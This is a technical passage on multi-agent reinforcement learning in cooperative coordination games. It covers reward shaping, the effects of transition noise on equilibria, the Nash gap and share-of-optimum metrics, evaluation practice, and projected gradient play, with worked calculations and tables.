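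Other recent work develops Chen and Zhang's design, in which the agents choose in order and see all earlier actions. With this design, agents in the three-agent game can learn from the random start where independent learners get stuck. With noise of 0.1 and the third agent still choosing at random, landing in 0 is worth 0.8 more to agent 2 if agent 1 aimed for 0, and 0.8 less if agent 1 aimed for 1. Agent 2 therefore learns to follow agent 1.

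Chen, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Convergence Rates of Bayesian Network Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that policy gradient with a log barrier gets close to the best return in this design. For three agents with two actions each, the leading term of their bound on the number of steps is 4,608 times that of the bound for reaching a near-equilibrium. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, so the factor is a poor guide to actual running times.

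Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Policy Gradient for Bayesian Network Policies in Markov Potential Games*, extend this approach to the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update to account for how strongly it changes the policy. They note that equilibria of independent policies "can be arbitrarily suboptimal" and attribute this to the inability of such policies to represent correlated actions. That can't be the explanation in a shared-reward game whose agents all see the global state, because some best policy is always deterministic and needs no correlation. Independent agents can therefore represent the best policy of the coordination game, but they may not be able to reach it by learning.

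The convergence rates in that paper also depend on the assumption that, under every possible policy, each agent's best action is better than its second-best by at least some fixed margin. Coordination games violate this assumption because the two actions are equally good at a tipping point. The 2024 result doesn't need the assumption, so its guarantee is more relevant to the coordination game.

Letting every agent see every earlier action becomes resource-intensive in large teams. *Correlated Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Subteams* (2026) instead divides the agents into groups that coordinate fully within themselves and only partly with each other. Its proof of convergence to near-optimal policies requires the environment to be decomposable. The unanimity reward fits this approach poorly, because whether one group's agreement earns any reward depends on where all the other groups are.

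### Changing rewards without moving the optimum

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to make learning easier. The standard safe method assigns a number B(s) to each global state and adds γB(s′) − B(s) whenever the agents move from s to s′. The discounted additions cancel over time except for −B of the first state, which no policy can influence. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* proves that this shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a Markov game unchanged.

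Such shaping therefore cannot remove a bad agreement in the coordination game. Suppose B counts the agents in state 0. An agent gets a bonus for moving there but loses it at the next step. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so exact gradients are identical with and without the shaping. Shaping can still help learners that work from samples or rough value estimates, because it changes the rewards they receive early in training. Anyone who uses it should compute the share of the optimum from the original rewards, since the shift changes the ratio between returns.

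A bonus that the agents keep lowers the tipping point. In the two-agent game with rewards of 3 and 2, suppose the shared reward rises by c for each agent in state 0. The tipping point then falls from 0.40 to (2 − c)/5. At c = 2 it reaches zero, so landing in 0 is at least as good as landing in 1 whatever the partner does. The optimum is unchanged, but an agent no longer loses reward by leaving the bad agreement. Such a bonus is sensible in an application where the designer knows which convention is better, but in a test it steers the agents toward the convention they are supposed to find on their own.

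Adding a bonus of c for any agreement has the opposite effect. The rewards become 3 + c and 2 + c, and the tipping point rises towards 0.50 as c grows. Agents are then more likely to settle in the worse place, though they lose a smaller fraction of the reward. The optimum is again unchanged, which shows that preserving it guarantees little about what agents learn.

Even rescaling the rewards needs some care. Multiplying every reward by 3 preserves the equilibria and the tipping point, but it also triples the gradient, so a learning rate of 0.1 behaves like one of 0.3, and a log barrier with a fixed coefficient becomes relatively weaker. In the 2024 bound for agents that see one another's actions, the leading term grows with the square of the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. Tripling the rewards therefore multiplies that term by nine if the tolerance δ stays fixed, but leaves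 it unchanged if δ also triples. Chen and colleagues derive the largest safe learning step for rewards between 0 and 1, but the rewards in their game go up to 3, so they should be divided by 3 before applying that limit.

Adding a constant to every reward changes neither the gradients nor the equilibria, but it changes the score as a share of the optimum. Without noise, and ignoring the random first step, two agents that always meet at 1 score 2/3 with rewards of 3, 2 and 0. The same behaviour scores 3/4 if every reward goes up by 1, and 99% if every reward goes up by 100. Keeping the reward for a mismatch at zero prevents a poor agreement from looking almost perfect.

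## Setting the transition noise

The transition noise ε is the chance that an agent lands in the place it was not aiming for. Zhang et al., Chen et al., and Chen and Zhang all set it to 0.1. Agents always land where they aim when ε = 0, and their actions have no effect when ε = 0.5.

Changing this number changes the highest reward the agents can earn, the effect of each action, the set of equilibria and how often each global state occurs. The table gives calculated values for two agents with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.95.

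| ε | Chance that both land in 0 if both aim for it | Average reward, always aiming for 0 | Average reward, always aiming for 1 | Chance of aiming for 0 in the mixed equilibrium | Strict equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.81 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.63 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.32 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 1.07 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 7 |
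| 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.67 | None | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.68 | None | 1 |

The same ε can mean different amounts of noise in different games. Zhang and colleagues' grid game also has ε = 0.1, but its agents can slip in either direction along each of two axes, so an agent that tries to stay in the middle square succeeds only 64% of the time.

### A lower ceiling on the reward

If N agents all aim for 0, they all land there with probability (1 − ε)^N. At ε = 0.1, this probability is 0.81 for two agents, 0.73 for three and 0.59 for five. To keep it at 0.81, a designer would have to lower ε to about 0.07 for three agents and 0.04 for five.

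The average reward also depends on how partial agreement is rewarded. Under Chen and colleagues' pseudocode, agents that always aim for 0 average a reward of 2.45 per step with two agents, 2.22 with three and 2.76 with five. The five-agent group is the least likely to have every agent land in 0, but it averages the most because it needs only four there for the full reward. At least four land there 92% of the time.

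Dividing a learner's return by the best return attainable at the same noise level corrects for the fact that noise lowers the best return. However, noise also narrows the gap in reward between the two agreements, so the same failure scores higher in a noisier game. With rewards of 2 and 1, always aiming for 0 earns 1 − 2ε more per step than always aiming for 1. Agents that settle on the worse agreement therefore earn 50% of the best average reward without noise, 51% at ε = 0.1 and 63% at ε = 0.3.

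### Weaker actions and slower learning

An agent that aims for 0 with probability p lands there with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

At ε = 0.1, raising p by 0.10 raises the chance of landing in 0 by only 0.08. The partner's actions lose influence in the same way. If both agents ignore the global state, aiming for 0 instead of 1 changes an agent's average next reward by

3(1 − 2ε)² × (p − p*),

where p is now the partner's probability of aiming for 0 and p* is its value in the mixed equilibrium. The factor (1 − 2ε)² is 0.64 at ε = 0.1 and 0.16 at ε = 0.3. Near the mixed equilibrium, learners therefore need about four times as many gradient updates at 0.3 as at 0.1 to make the same progress.

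An experimenter who allows the same number of updates at every noise level could mistake this slowness for a failure to agree. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman et al., 2021) reports a similar delay in congestion games, where learners stayed near an equilibrium for many updates when transitions were very random. The experimenter can raise the learning rate to compensate for the weaker gradient, or train until the Nash gap is small and report the number of updates separately.

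### When the worse agreement stops being an equilibrium

In the mixed equilibrium, each agent must land in 0 with probability 1/3, the tipping point for rewards of 2 and 1. Setting ε + (1 − 2ε)p equal to 1/3 and solving for p gives

p* = (1 − 3ε) / (3(1 − 2ε)).

Zhang and colleagues give the same formula. They confirm that it gives an equilibrium by showing that both actions then have the same value in every global state. When they started gradient learners close to this equilibrium, the learners moved away, as expected at a saddle point.

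As noise increases, p* falls, so aiming for 0 becomes the better choice at a lower probability that the partner also aims for 0. Suppose two agents ignore the global state, start with random probabilities of aiming for 0 and follow exact gradients in very small steps. They end up at 1 if their starting probabilities sum to less than 2p*. Without noise, this happens in 22% of starts. The share falls to 17% at ε = 0.1, 10% at ε = 0.2 and about 1% at ε = 0.3.

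At ε = 1/3, p* reaches zero and the mixed equilibrium merges with the policy of always aiming for 1. Above that level, a partner that always aims for 1 lands in 0 by accident more than a third of the time, so the best reply is to aim for 0, and always aiming for 1 is no longer an equilibrium. More noise therefore makes the choice easier but reduces the reward for the right choice.

The threshold is the tipping point, so it depends on the rewards. It is 0.40 in Chen and colleagues' two-agent game, where the rewards are 3 and 2. In their three-agent game, the tipping point is 0.50 under the rule in the paper's pseudocode, and no useful amount of noise removes the worse agreement. Under the rule in the paper's prose, ε = 0.38 is enough to remove it.

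Policies that respond to the global state have thresholds of their own. The one-step test from the section on local states, repeated at other noise levels with rewards of 2 and 1, gives these results:

- Above ε = 0.127, the two policies that only narrowly passed at 0.1 fail. They tell agents to aim for 1 except after one of the two split states.
- Four more policies fail between 0.26 and 0.30.
- At 1/3, always aiming for 1 fails, along with two of the four policies that tell agents to swap places.
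- Above 0.374, always aiming for 0 is the only strict equilibrium left.

To keep all 13 conventions, a designer should therefore set ε below 0.127, as the published value is. When ε is between 1/3 and 0.374, always aiming for 1 is no longer an equilibrium, but agents can still settle on a convention in which they aim for 1 after some global states.

Noise can also create an equilibrium. With rewards of 3 and 2, all 13 strict equilibria remain until ε reaches about 0.37, and a fourteenth exists between about 0.22 and 0.35. In the fourteenth, agents that are together stay where they are, and agents that are apart both aim for 0. At low noise, when both agents are at 1, either one gains by moving to 0 because its partner then follows. With more noise, the pair is less likely to remain at 0, so the move is no longer worth the lost reward.

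### When randomness favours the wrong choice

More noise favours whichever action does better against a partner that moves at random. That action leads to the better agreement in the two-agent coordination game, but to the worst equilibrium in a penalty game analysed by Garrido-Merchán. In the penalty game, two Q-learners whose partners explore at random settle on that equilibrium and receive a payoff of 4 instead of 10.

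The five-agent design with a near-miss penalty has the same problem. With a penalty of 1, always aiming for 1 earns more than always aiming for 0 once ε exceeds about 0.17.

An agent's exploration affects its partner much as transition noise does. If an agent replaces its chosen action with a random one with probability ρ, its chance of landing in the unintended place rises to ε + (1 − 2ε)ρ/2. With rewards of 2 and 1 and ε = 0.1, always aiming for the reward of 1 stops being the best reply when ρ exceeds 0.58. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) likewise finds that the number of stable equilibria in a two-player cooperation game depends on the level of exploration. Unlike transition noise, exploration can stop after training, so that it no longer lowers the final reward, but the worse equilibrium may then return.

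### Keeping every global state in play

The convergence proofs of Zhang and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues assume that every global state has a positive chance of occurring under every policy. They need this assumption because the gradient for an action in a given state is proportional to how often that state occurs, with later visits counting for less. If a state never occurs, its gradient is zero, and learning cannot correct a bad choice in that state. The bounds on learning time also contain a constant that grows as some states become rarer.

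Noise makes every state possible. When ε = 0.1, two agents that always aim for 0 still land in (1,1) at 1% of steps. The published experiments do not need noise for this, because they start from a random global state. With a discount factor of 0.95, the random start alone gives each of the four states at least 1.25% of the total discounted weight. For agents that always aim for 0, noise of 0.1 raises the weight of (1,1) to 2.2%, and noise of 0.2 raises it to 5.1%. Noise can therefore speed up learning in rare states, though it also weakens the effect of each action.

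The random start is not enough for Zhang and colleagues' proof for their sample-based learning method, which requires every state to remain reachable from any state, under any policy, with at least some fixed probability. In the two-agent game, the largest such probability is ε². Their bound on the number of samples grows with the inverse square of this probability, so lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by 10,000. The increase should be much smaller in practice, because the method also forces each agent to keep trying both actions.

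Transition noise changes where agents land, but it does not ensure that they try every action. Chen and Zhang's most connected design fell short of the best return even at ε = 0.1. They attribute this to combinations of global states and earlier actions whose probability fell to zero during training. These combinations depend on what an agent chose, not on where it landed, so accidental landings do not restore them.

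### Noise in a signal of past cooperation

Zhang and colleagues varied ε in their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where ε is the chance that the signal of past cooperation is wrong. Each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. The researchers ran ten batches of 100 trials at each noise level, always starting near the cooperative equilibrium.

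| ε | Calculated loss from betraying once after a good signal | Trials that reached the cooperative equilibrium (mean ± standard deviation across batches) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 47.8% ± 5.1 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 | 66.3% ± 4.3 |
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 77.4% ± 2.8 |

Less noise helped here because cooperation depends on the signal. Betraying after a good signal earns 1 extra immediately but makes a bad signal more likely at the next step, and a bad signal leads both agents to betray. When the signal is often wrong, betrayal has less effect on what follows. From the published rewards, cooperation is a strict equilibrium only if

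γ(1 − 2ε) > 1/2,

which means that ε must be below 0.237 when γ = 0.95.

In the coordination game, by contrast, noise changes where the agents end up and therefore what they earn. It weakens the worse agreement, because a partner that aims for 1 sometimes ends up at 0. The better agreement does not depend on a signal. The improvement from 47.8% to 77.4% in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore no reason to expect less noise to help here.

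Zhang and colleagues took this Prisoner's Dilemma from *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015). In that paper's simulation, each reward was higher by 2 and the signal error was 0.3. By the condition above, cooperation cannot be an equilibrium with that much error, whatever the discount factor. The learners were at an equilibrium 99.8% of the time when they kept their policies fixed for 10,000 steps between updates, but that equilibrium must have been mutual betrayal.

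### Learning from noisy outcomes

*Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 2013), originally a 1996 conference paper, did vary the noise in a coordination game. Two agents each aim for one of two locations and receive 1 if they meet at either and 0 otherwise. Each agent sees where its partner landed but not where its partner aimed, so it estimates how often the partner aims for each location and chooses the best reply to that estimate.

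Boutilier tested error probabilities of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, with 1,000 trials each. The agents took longer to coordinate when errors were rarer. If they start by choosing different locations, each expects the other to stay there, so both switch and miss each other again. They can repeat this many times until an error sends one of them to the wrong place.

The agents do better with no errors than with rare ones. Without errors, after two mismatches each agent has seen its partner choose each location once, so both choose at random again and have an even chance of meeting. Rare errors prevent these exact ties by making the agents' estimates slightly uneven. Results at ε = 0.01 therefore may not resemble those at ε = 0.

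Boutilier's result has little relevance to the gradient experiments. Both meeting places were equally good, so Boutilier measured how quickly agents agreed, not whether they chose the better place. Lucky accidents also don't affect exact gradients, though they could affect learners that work from samples.

Any noise makes the problem harder for some of those learners. *SCC-rFMQ Learning in Cooperative Markov Games with Continuous Actions* (2018) describes optimistic Q-learners, which raise an action's estimated value after a good result but ignore worse ones. They can find the best policy in deterministic cooperative games but may fail in stochastic ones. In the coordination game without noise, an agent can receive 2 only after aiming for 0. With noise, it can also receive 2 after aiming for 1, if both agents happen to land in 0. A learner that keeps only the best result for each action will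 eventually rate both actions equally. So the game can't test at ε = 0 whether a learner can tell a good action from one that got a good result by chance.

### A noise sweep that separates the effects

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor either of Chen's papers varied the noise in the coordination game, and Boutilier's version has no worse agreement to avoid. A more informative sweep would give the learners the same starting policies at ε = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and repeat the experiment with different rewards:

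| Rewards | Held constant as ε rises | Still changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 and 0 throughout | Nothing | All four effects |
| Reward for meeting at 1 raised to 1.16, 1.33 and 1.53 | The mixed equilibrium, at p* = 1/3 | The ceiling, the strength of actions and how often states occur |
| All rewards corrected for noise | The average next reward for every pair of aims | How often states occur and how reliably they reveal past actions |

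To correct the rewards for noise, the designer chooses values that cancel its effect on average:

- meeting at 0 pays (2(1 − ε)² + ε²) / (1 − 2ε)²
- meeting at 1 pays ((1 − ε)² + 2ε²) / (1 − 2ε)²
- landing apart pays −3ε(1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε)²

At ε = 0.1, these rewards are 2.55, 1.30 and −0.42. Two agents that both aim for 0 then average exactly 2 per step, as they would without noise. Agents that ignore the global state and follow exact gradients should learn identically at every noise level, which provides a check on the code. When agents can respond to the state, any differences between noise levels must come from how often the states occur or how well they reveal past actions.

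Two further comparisons would help explain the results. Multiplying the learning rate by 1/(1 − 2ε)² in the runs with unchanged rewards would show how much of any difference is due to slow learning. Starting every run with both agents at 1, instead of in a random global state, would show how much the learners rely on noise to reach the other states.

The sweep needs many starting policies. Chen and colleagues used ten in their experiments with tabular policies. With ten runs, the standard error of the share of runs that end at a particular equilibrium can be as high as 16 percentage points, about as large as the calculated difference between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3 for agents that ignore the state. With 1,000 runs, it is at most 1.6 points.

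## Scoring a learner

Two scores describe the policies a group of learners ends up with. The Nash gap shows whether any agent could still gain by changing its policy alone, and the share of the optimum shows how good the outcome is. Let V(π) be the return of a set of policies π, averaged over the random first state. Then

Nash gap(π) = the largest value, over all agents i, of [best V(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − V(π)]

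share of the optimum(π) = V(π) / best V(π′)

In the first formula, agent i may choose any new policy πᵢ′ while the other agents keep their policies π₋ᵢ. In the second, all agents may change their policies at once. The gap has the same units as the return, so tripling every reward triples the gap but does not change the share. Dividing each gap by the best return in its game allows comparison between games.

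### Computing both scores exactly

1. **Find the policies' return.** In global state s, agent i lands in 0 with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)πᵢ(0|s), where πᵢ(0|s) is its probability of aiming for 0. Multiplying the agents' landing probabilities gives P(s′|s), the chance of each next state. Solve the linear equations V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s)V(s′), one for each global state, and average the solutions over the first states.
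2. **Find each agent's best reply.** Fix the other agents' policies and average over their actions. This leaves an ordinary single-agent problem, which Zhang and colleagues call the agent's "averaged" Markov decision process. Compute the return of the agent's current policy, switch to the better action in every state, and repeat until nothing changes. Subtract V(π) from the final return. The largest difference across the agents is the Nash gap.
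3. **Find the best joint return.** Treat the group as one agent that picks joint actions. Including correlated policies doesn't inflate the answer because, as Chen and Zhang also note, some best policy is always deterministic. In the coordination game, it's enough to find the joint action with the highest average next reward and repeat it forever.

The Nash gap can never exceed the best return minus V(π), because a change by one agent is also a change to the joint policy. This inequality is a useful check on the code.

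A shortcut for the second step can understate the gap. In their grid game, Zhang and colleagues measured the gap by the largest gain from changing one action. If two agents choose at random in the game with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, changing one action gains 0.19, but always aiming for 0 gains 3.80. With a discount factor of 0.95, the full gap can be up to 20 times the one-step gain.

The score also depends on whether the policy includes forced exploration. Two agents that have fully agreed on 0 but must choose a random action 10% of the time have a Nash gap of 1.20 and a share of 92%, although they have nothing left to learn. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) switch learning off during evaluation and make each policy act deterministically. That would remove the problem here, but it would also turn two agents at the mixed equilibrium into agents that always aim for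 1. For policies that still mix their actions, it is safer to report scores for both the original and the deterministic versions.

### Why one score is not enough

The table gives calculated scores for Zhang and colleagues' two-agent game with ε = 0.1.

| Policy of both agents | Return | Nash gap | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always aim for 0 | 31.72 | 0 | 100% |
| Stay if together, aim for 0 after a split | 30.33 | 0.78 | 96% |
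| Always aim for 1 | 16.52 | 0 | 52% |
| Choose at random | 15.00 | 3.80 | 47% |
| Mixed equilibrium | 13.42 | 0 | 42% |

A pair of agents that always aim for 1 has a Nash gap of zero but earns about half the attainable return. A pair that stays together and goes to 0 after a split earns nearly all of it, but one agent can still gain by leaving 1, so learning isn't over. Ranking by the Nash gap alone would put the first pair ahead even though it earns less, and the share of attainable return alone would not show that only the first pair is stuck at an equilibrium.

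A zero gap is very weak evidence of quality in this game. Of the 13 strict equilibria, five score between 52% and 61%, the four in which agents swap places score between 73% and 79%, and the remaining four score above 90%. Similarly, the gap falls to zero in every run plotted in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, but the runs level off at different total rewards.

In those runs the reward rises steadily but the gap sometimes goes up, which is normal. Suppose both agents start just above the mixed equilibrium and become more likely to aim for 0 at the same rate. The gap rises from almost zero to about 4.6, because each agent's growing preference for 0 gives the other more reason to go there, and then falls back to zero. An experimenter who stops training the first time the gap is small could therefore stop at a saddle point.

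In their convergence theorems, Chen and colleagues bound the smallest gap reached so far, and Zhang and colleagues bound the average squared gap. Neither result bounds the gap at the last step, so a paper should state which step it scores.

### Two meanings of "price of anarchy"

Chen and colleagues call the share of the optimum the price of anarchy (POA). For any set of independent policies, they define it as the sum of all agents' returns divided by the largest possible sum. When all agents receive the same reward, the number of agents cancels out, so the POA is one agent's return divided by the largest possible return.

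Game theorists usually define the price of anarchy differently, as a fixed property of a game that compares its worst equilibrium with its best outcome. (Some authors invert the ratio, so that it is at least 1.) In that sense, Zhang and colleagues' game has a price of anarchy of at most 0.42, the share at the mixed equilibrium, and no learning algorithm can change it. A curve labelled "POA" that climbs towards 1 during training makes sense only under the newer definition, where higher is better.

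Chen and colleagues' theory is closer to the usual meaning. One of their theorems gives a minimum share for every near-equilibrium of a "smooth" game, roughly one in which each agent has limited influence on the others' returns. Any such guarantee for exact equilibria must hold for the worst one, so it could not exceed 42% in the two-agent game above. In their experiments, they instead report the share that each algorithm's policies reached, which may be far higher.

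### Reference points for the published curves

A share of 0.7 sounds respectable until one knows what a poor policy earns. These values follow from Chen and colleagues' pseudocode with a discount factor of 0.95 and ε = 0.1:

| | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best return | 47.80 | 43.10 | 53.78 |
| Share, choosing at random | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Nash gap, choosing at random | 3.80 | 0 | 0.95 |
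| Share, always aiming for 1 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nash gap, always aiming for 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Take three agents that always aim for 1. The number that land in 0 by accident is 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.729, 0.243, 0.027 and 0.001. The rewards in these cases are 2, 1, 0 and 3, so the average is

0.729 × 2 + 0.243 × 1 + 0.027 × 0 + 0.001 × 3 = 1.704.

The first reward comes from the random start and averages 1. Later rewards have a total weight of 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the return is 1 + 19 × 1.704 = 33.38. Always aiming for 0 averages 2.216 per later step, which gives a return of 1 + 19 × 2.216 = 43.10. The share is 33.38/43.10 = 0.77.

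If the experiments instead followed the rule in the paper's prose, random play would score 0.42 with three agents and 0.45 with five, and always aiming for 1 would score 0.62 with three and 0.66 with five.

Chen and colleagues drew the initial policy parameters from a normal distribution centred on zero, so their average curves should begin close to the values for random play. The values for always aiming for 1 are more useful at the end of the curves. If the final mean share is 0.85 and every run ended in either the best agreement or the worst, then 53% of runs found the best agreement with two agents, but only 34% did with three. The same mean share can therefore reflect different success rates when the number of agents differs.

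### Starting points and the spread of outcomes

When learners use exact gradients, a run's result depends only on its settings and starting policies, so the sample size is the number of starting points. Chen and colleagues used 10 starting points for policies stored as tables. For neural networks, they used 20 and plotted means with standard errors.

Ten runs is also the default in the field's best-known protocol, *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (multi-agent reinforcement learning), by Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues. They reviewed 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022 and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Many recent papers still use fewer than ten runs. Cardei and colleagues used five, as did *Cooperating with Future Collaborators* (2026) and *SACHI* (2026).

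These numbers reflect how much compute large environments need, but they are too small to measure how often agents agree on the wrong outcome. If ten runs out of ten find the best agreement, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. With five runs, it could be 45%. There is little excuse for using only ten runs when, as Chen and colleagues report, a two-agent run of 400 iterations takes about 30 seconds. At that speed, 1,000 runs would take a little over eight hours, even one after another.

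The mean does not show which equilibrium each of those runs reached. In Chen and colleagues' two-agent game, a mean share of 0.84 could come from half the runs ending at 1.00 and half at 0.68, or from every run ending in a convention where agents that are together keep swapping places. A paper should therefore give the number of runs that ended at each equilibrium. The final policy tables identify the equilibrium better than the return does, since some conventions have nearly equal returns. Runs whose Nash gap is still above a stated tolerance belong in a separate "not settled" row.

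Zhang and colleagues reported this kind of frequency for their Prisoner's Dilemma, but not for the coordination game. Their plot for that game omits some equilibria that few starting points lead to. The Prisoner's Dilemma figures also show why a paper should label its error bars. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation between batches is about three times the standard error for all trials combined.

### Adapting the standard protocol

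Some of Gorsane and colleagues' advice applies directly, such as publishing the raw results, the code and every setting. Their default of 32 evaluation episodes per checkpoint is unnecessary here, even for learners that train on samples, because the experimenter can compute any policy table's return exactly.

They recommend combining results across tasks with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores so that outliers don't dominate. In a coordination game, the outliers may be the failures that the experiment is meant to find. If eight of ten two-agent runs score 1.00 and two score 0.68, the interquartile mean is 1.00, while the ordinary mean is 0.94. Performance profiles, which they also recommend, are a much better fit. A profile shows the fraction of runs that score above each possible threshold, so each equilibrium that many runs reach appears as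 a step.

The protocol also rescales returns so that the lowest return among the compared algorithms becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This is reasonable when the best possible return is unknown. Here it could give a score of 1 to an algorithm that always settles on the worse place, if the other algorithms did even worse. Dividing by the best possible return, which is known here, avoids this.

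The choice of test settings can also change the result of a comparison. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed published data on 14 maps of a StarCraft benchmark, where QMIX had outperformed VDN. On a plausible selection of six of those maps, the difference disappeared. An experimenter with a coordination game can choose the number of agents, the noise and the reward rule, and should fix all three before seeing any results.

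### Tuning budgets

Gorsane and colleagues ask researchers to tune all competing algorithms with the same compute budget. Chen and colleagues tried five strengths of the log barrier for each regularised algorithm and kept the one with the best share. They chose K, the number of inner updates in their best-response method, from five values in the same way. They list only one learning rate, 0.1, so they did no comparable search for the plain policy gradient.

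Picking the best of several settings and reporting its winning score can inflate a result. If five settings make no difference, and each is tested from ten fresh starting points with an even chance of success in every run, the best of the five will succeed in 6.8 runs out of ten on average, not 5. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by giving all the algorithms the same starting policies, so settings with no effect would produce identical results. But settings that happen to suit those ten policies could still look better than they are. Choosing settings on one set of starting policies and reporting results on another avoids this problem.

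Running both algorithms from the same starting points also lets the experimenter count the starts from which one reached a better equilibrium than the other. This gives a sharper comparison than two means with overlapping error bars, which ignore the pairing between runs.

### Keeping speed apart from quality

*SACHI* reports final performance and learning speed separately. It measures speed by the normalised area under the learning curve, but in a coordination game this measure mixes speed with quality. Suppose one two-agent learner settles at 0.68 almost immediately, while another stays at 0.52 for 300 updates and then scores 1.00 for the last 100. The first has an area of 0.68 and the second 0.64, so the first ranks higher even though it never learns to coordinate fully.

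A cleaner measure of speed is the number of updates until the Nash gap drops below, say, 1% of the best return and stays there. The share at the end measures quality. The paper should define both "the end" and "an update". Even careful papers can be unclear about the first. *SACHI* gives the averaging window as the last 10% of training in its text, but as 2% in the caption of its results table. An update also needs defining because, with K = 50, one outer step of Chen and colleagues' best-response method contains 50 inner updates for every agent, and the method then keeps only one agent's changes.

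### Looking at behaviour as well as return

*Coordination Matters* measures how a team works together as well as the usual quantity, what it earns. In the paper's main test environment, agents choose tasks at different locations, and an agent that loses a contested task must sit idle for a step. Among 121 pairs of methods whose returns differed by at most 1%, there were 31 in which agents using one method chose the same task at least twice as often as agents using the other. In 38 pairs, forced idling was at least twice as high with one method as with the other.

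In Zhang and colleagues' coordination game, pairs of agents can also behave differently but have nearly the same return. Two agents that stay together but aim for 1 after any split have a return of 17.9, and two that aim for 1 except after one of the split states have a return of 18.0. When both agents start at 0, however, the first pair's return is 21.5 and the second's is 19.1, because the first pair tries to stay at 0 and the second leaves at once. Reporting the return from each first state, along with the fraction of time the agents spend together at 0, together at 1 and apart, would show this difference with almost no extra work.

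Such measures can mislead on their own. In a warehouse task with four agents, Cardei and colleagues found that one method almost never had its movements blocked but made only 0.12 deliveries per episode. Another method had about 14 times the rate of blocked movements and made 2.7 deliveries per episode. Two agents that always aim for 1 never disagree about where to go, but they earn only 52% of the best return.

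## Running learning algorithms on the game

The learners in this section all adjust their policies in the direction that raises the group's return, but they differ in how they use that direction to compute a new policy. This affects how fast they converge and sometimes which policies they converge to.

The two-agent game of Chen and colleagues, with rewards of 3, 2 and 0, is simple enough to show what the learners are climbing. Suppose each agent aims for 0 with the same probability after every global state, p₁ for agent 1 and p₂ for agent 2. With noise of 0.1, the average reward at the next step is

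1.2 + 3.2 × (p₁ − 0.375) × (p₂ − 0.375).

This is 2.45 if both always aim for 0, 1.65 if both always aim for 1, and 0.45 if they always aim for different places. At the mixed equilibrium, where both probabilities are 0.375, it is 1.2.

Agent 1's gradient measures how this average changes with p₁ while p₂ stays fixed, so it is proportional to p₂ − 0.375. Agent 1 shifts towards aiming for 0 if its partner aims for 0 more than 37.5% of the time, and towards aiming for 1 if its partner aims for 0 less often than that.

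Two agents that always aim for 1 therefore stay there. If each independently aimed for 0 with probability 10%, the average reward would fall from 1.65 to 1.44, and it would return to 1.65 only when that probability reached 75%. Even a planner who adjusted both agents' probabilities together in small steps would return to always aiming for 1. A single learner that sets the probability of each joint action can avoid this drop. It can move 10% of the probability from "both aim for 1" to "both aim for 0", which raises the average to 1.73. Independent policies can't make that change without also producing mismatches, which is why the guarantees below are for reaching an equilibrium, not necessarily the best one.

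### Projected gradient play

*Gradient play in stochastic games* studies the most direct method, in which each agent's parameters are its action probabilities. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the return agent i expects if it takes action a in global state s and everyone then follows the current policies. Let d(s) be the discounted number of visits to s, which adds up to 20 over all global states when γ = 0.95. With a learning rate of η, the update is

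new πᵢ(a|s) = projection of [πᵢ(a|s) + η × d(s) × Qᵢ(s, a)].

The projection finds the nearest valid set of probabilities. For example, if the step turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 1.1 and 0.5, the projection subtracts 0.3 from each and returns 0.8 and 0.2. If the subtraction would make one value negative, that action gets probability 0 and the other gets 1. Agents can therefore reach a deterministic policy exactly, in a finite number of steps.

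The proof of convergence relies on an inequality called gradient domination. Under this inequality, an agent's largest possible gain from changing its whole policy is at most M times the largest gain predicted from the gradient. M is the largest ratio between how often two sets of policies visit the same state, about 35.5 in the two-agent game. So if an agent cannot improve by following the gradient, it cannot improve by switching to any other policy. A single learner can therefore stop only at the optimum. With several learners, the inequality covers changes by one agent at a time, so the stopping points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

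The paper also proves that learners starting close enough to a strict equilibrium reach it in finitely many steps, but the guaranteed neighbourhood is tiny. In the game with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives a radius of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, measured in probability, around the equilibrium where agents always aim for 0. The real region of attraction is much larger, since 83% of random starts led to 0 in the earlier calculation for agents that ignore the state.

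In the experiments on that game, runs from different random starts ended at different strict equilibria with different total rewards. An equilibrium's guaranteed neighbourhood is larger when its actions beat the alternatives by a wider margin, which may explain why few starts led to some of the 13 equilibria. Two of the 13 pass the one-step test by only 0.013, compared with 1.36 for always aiming for 0.

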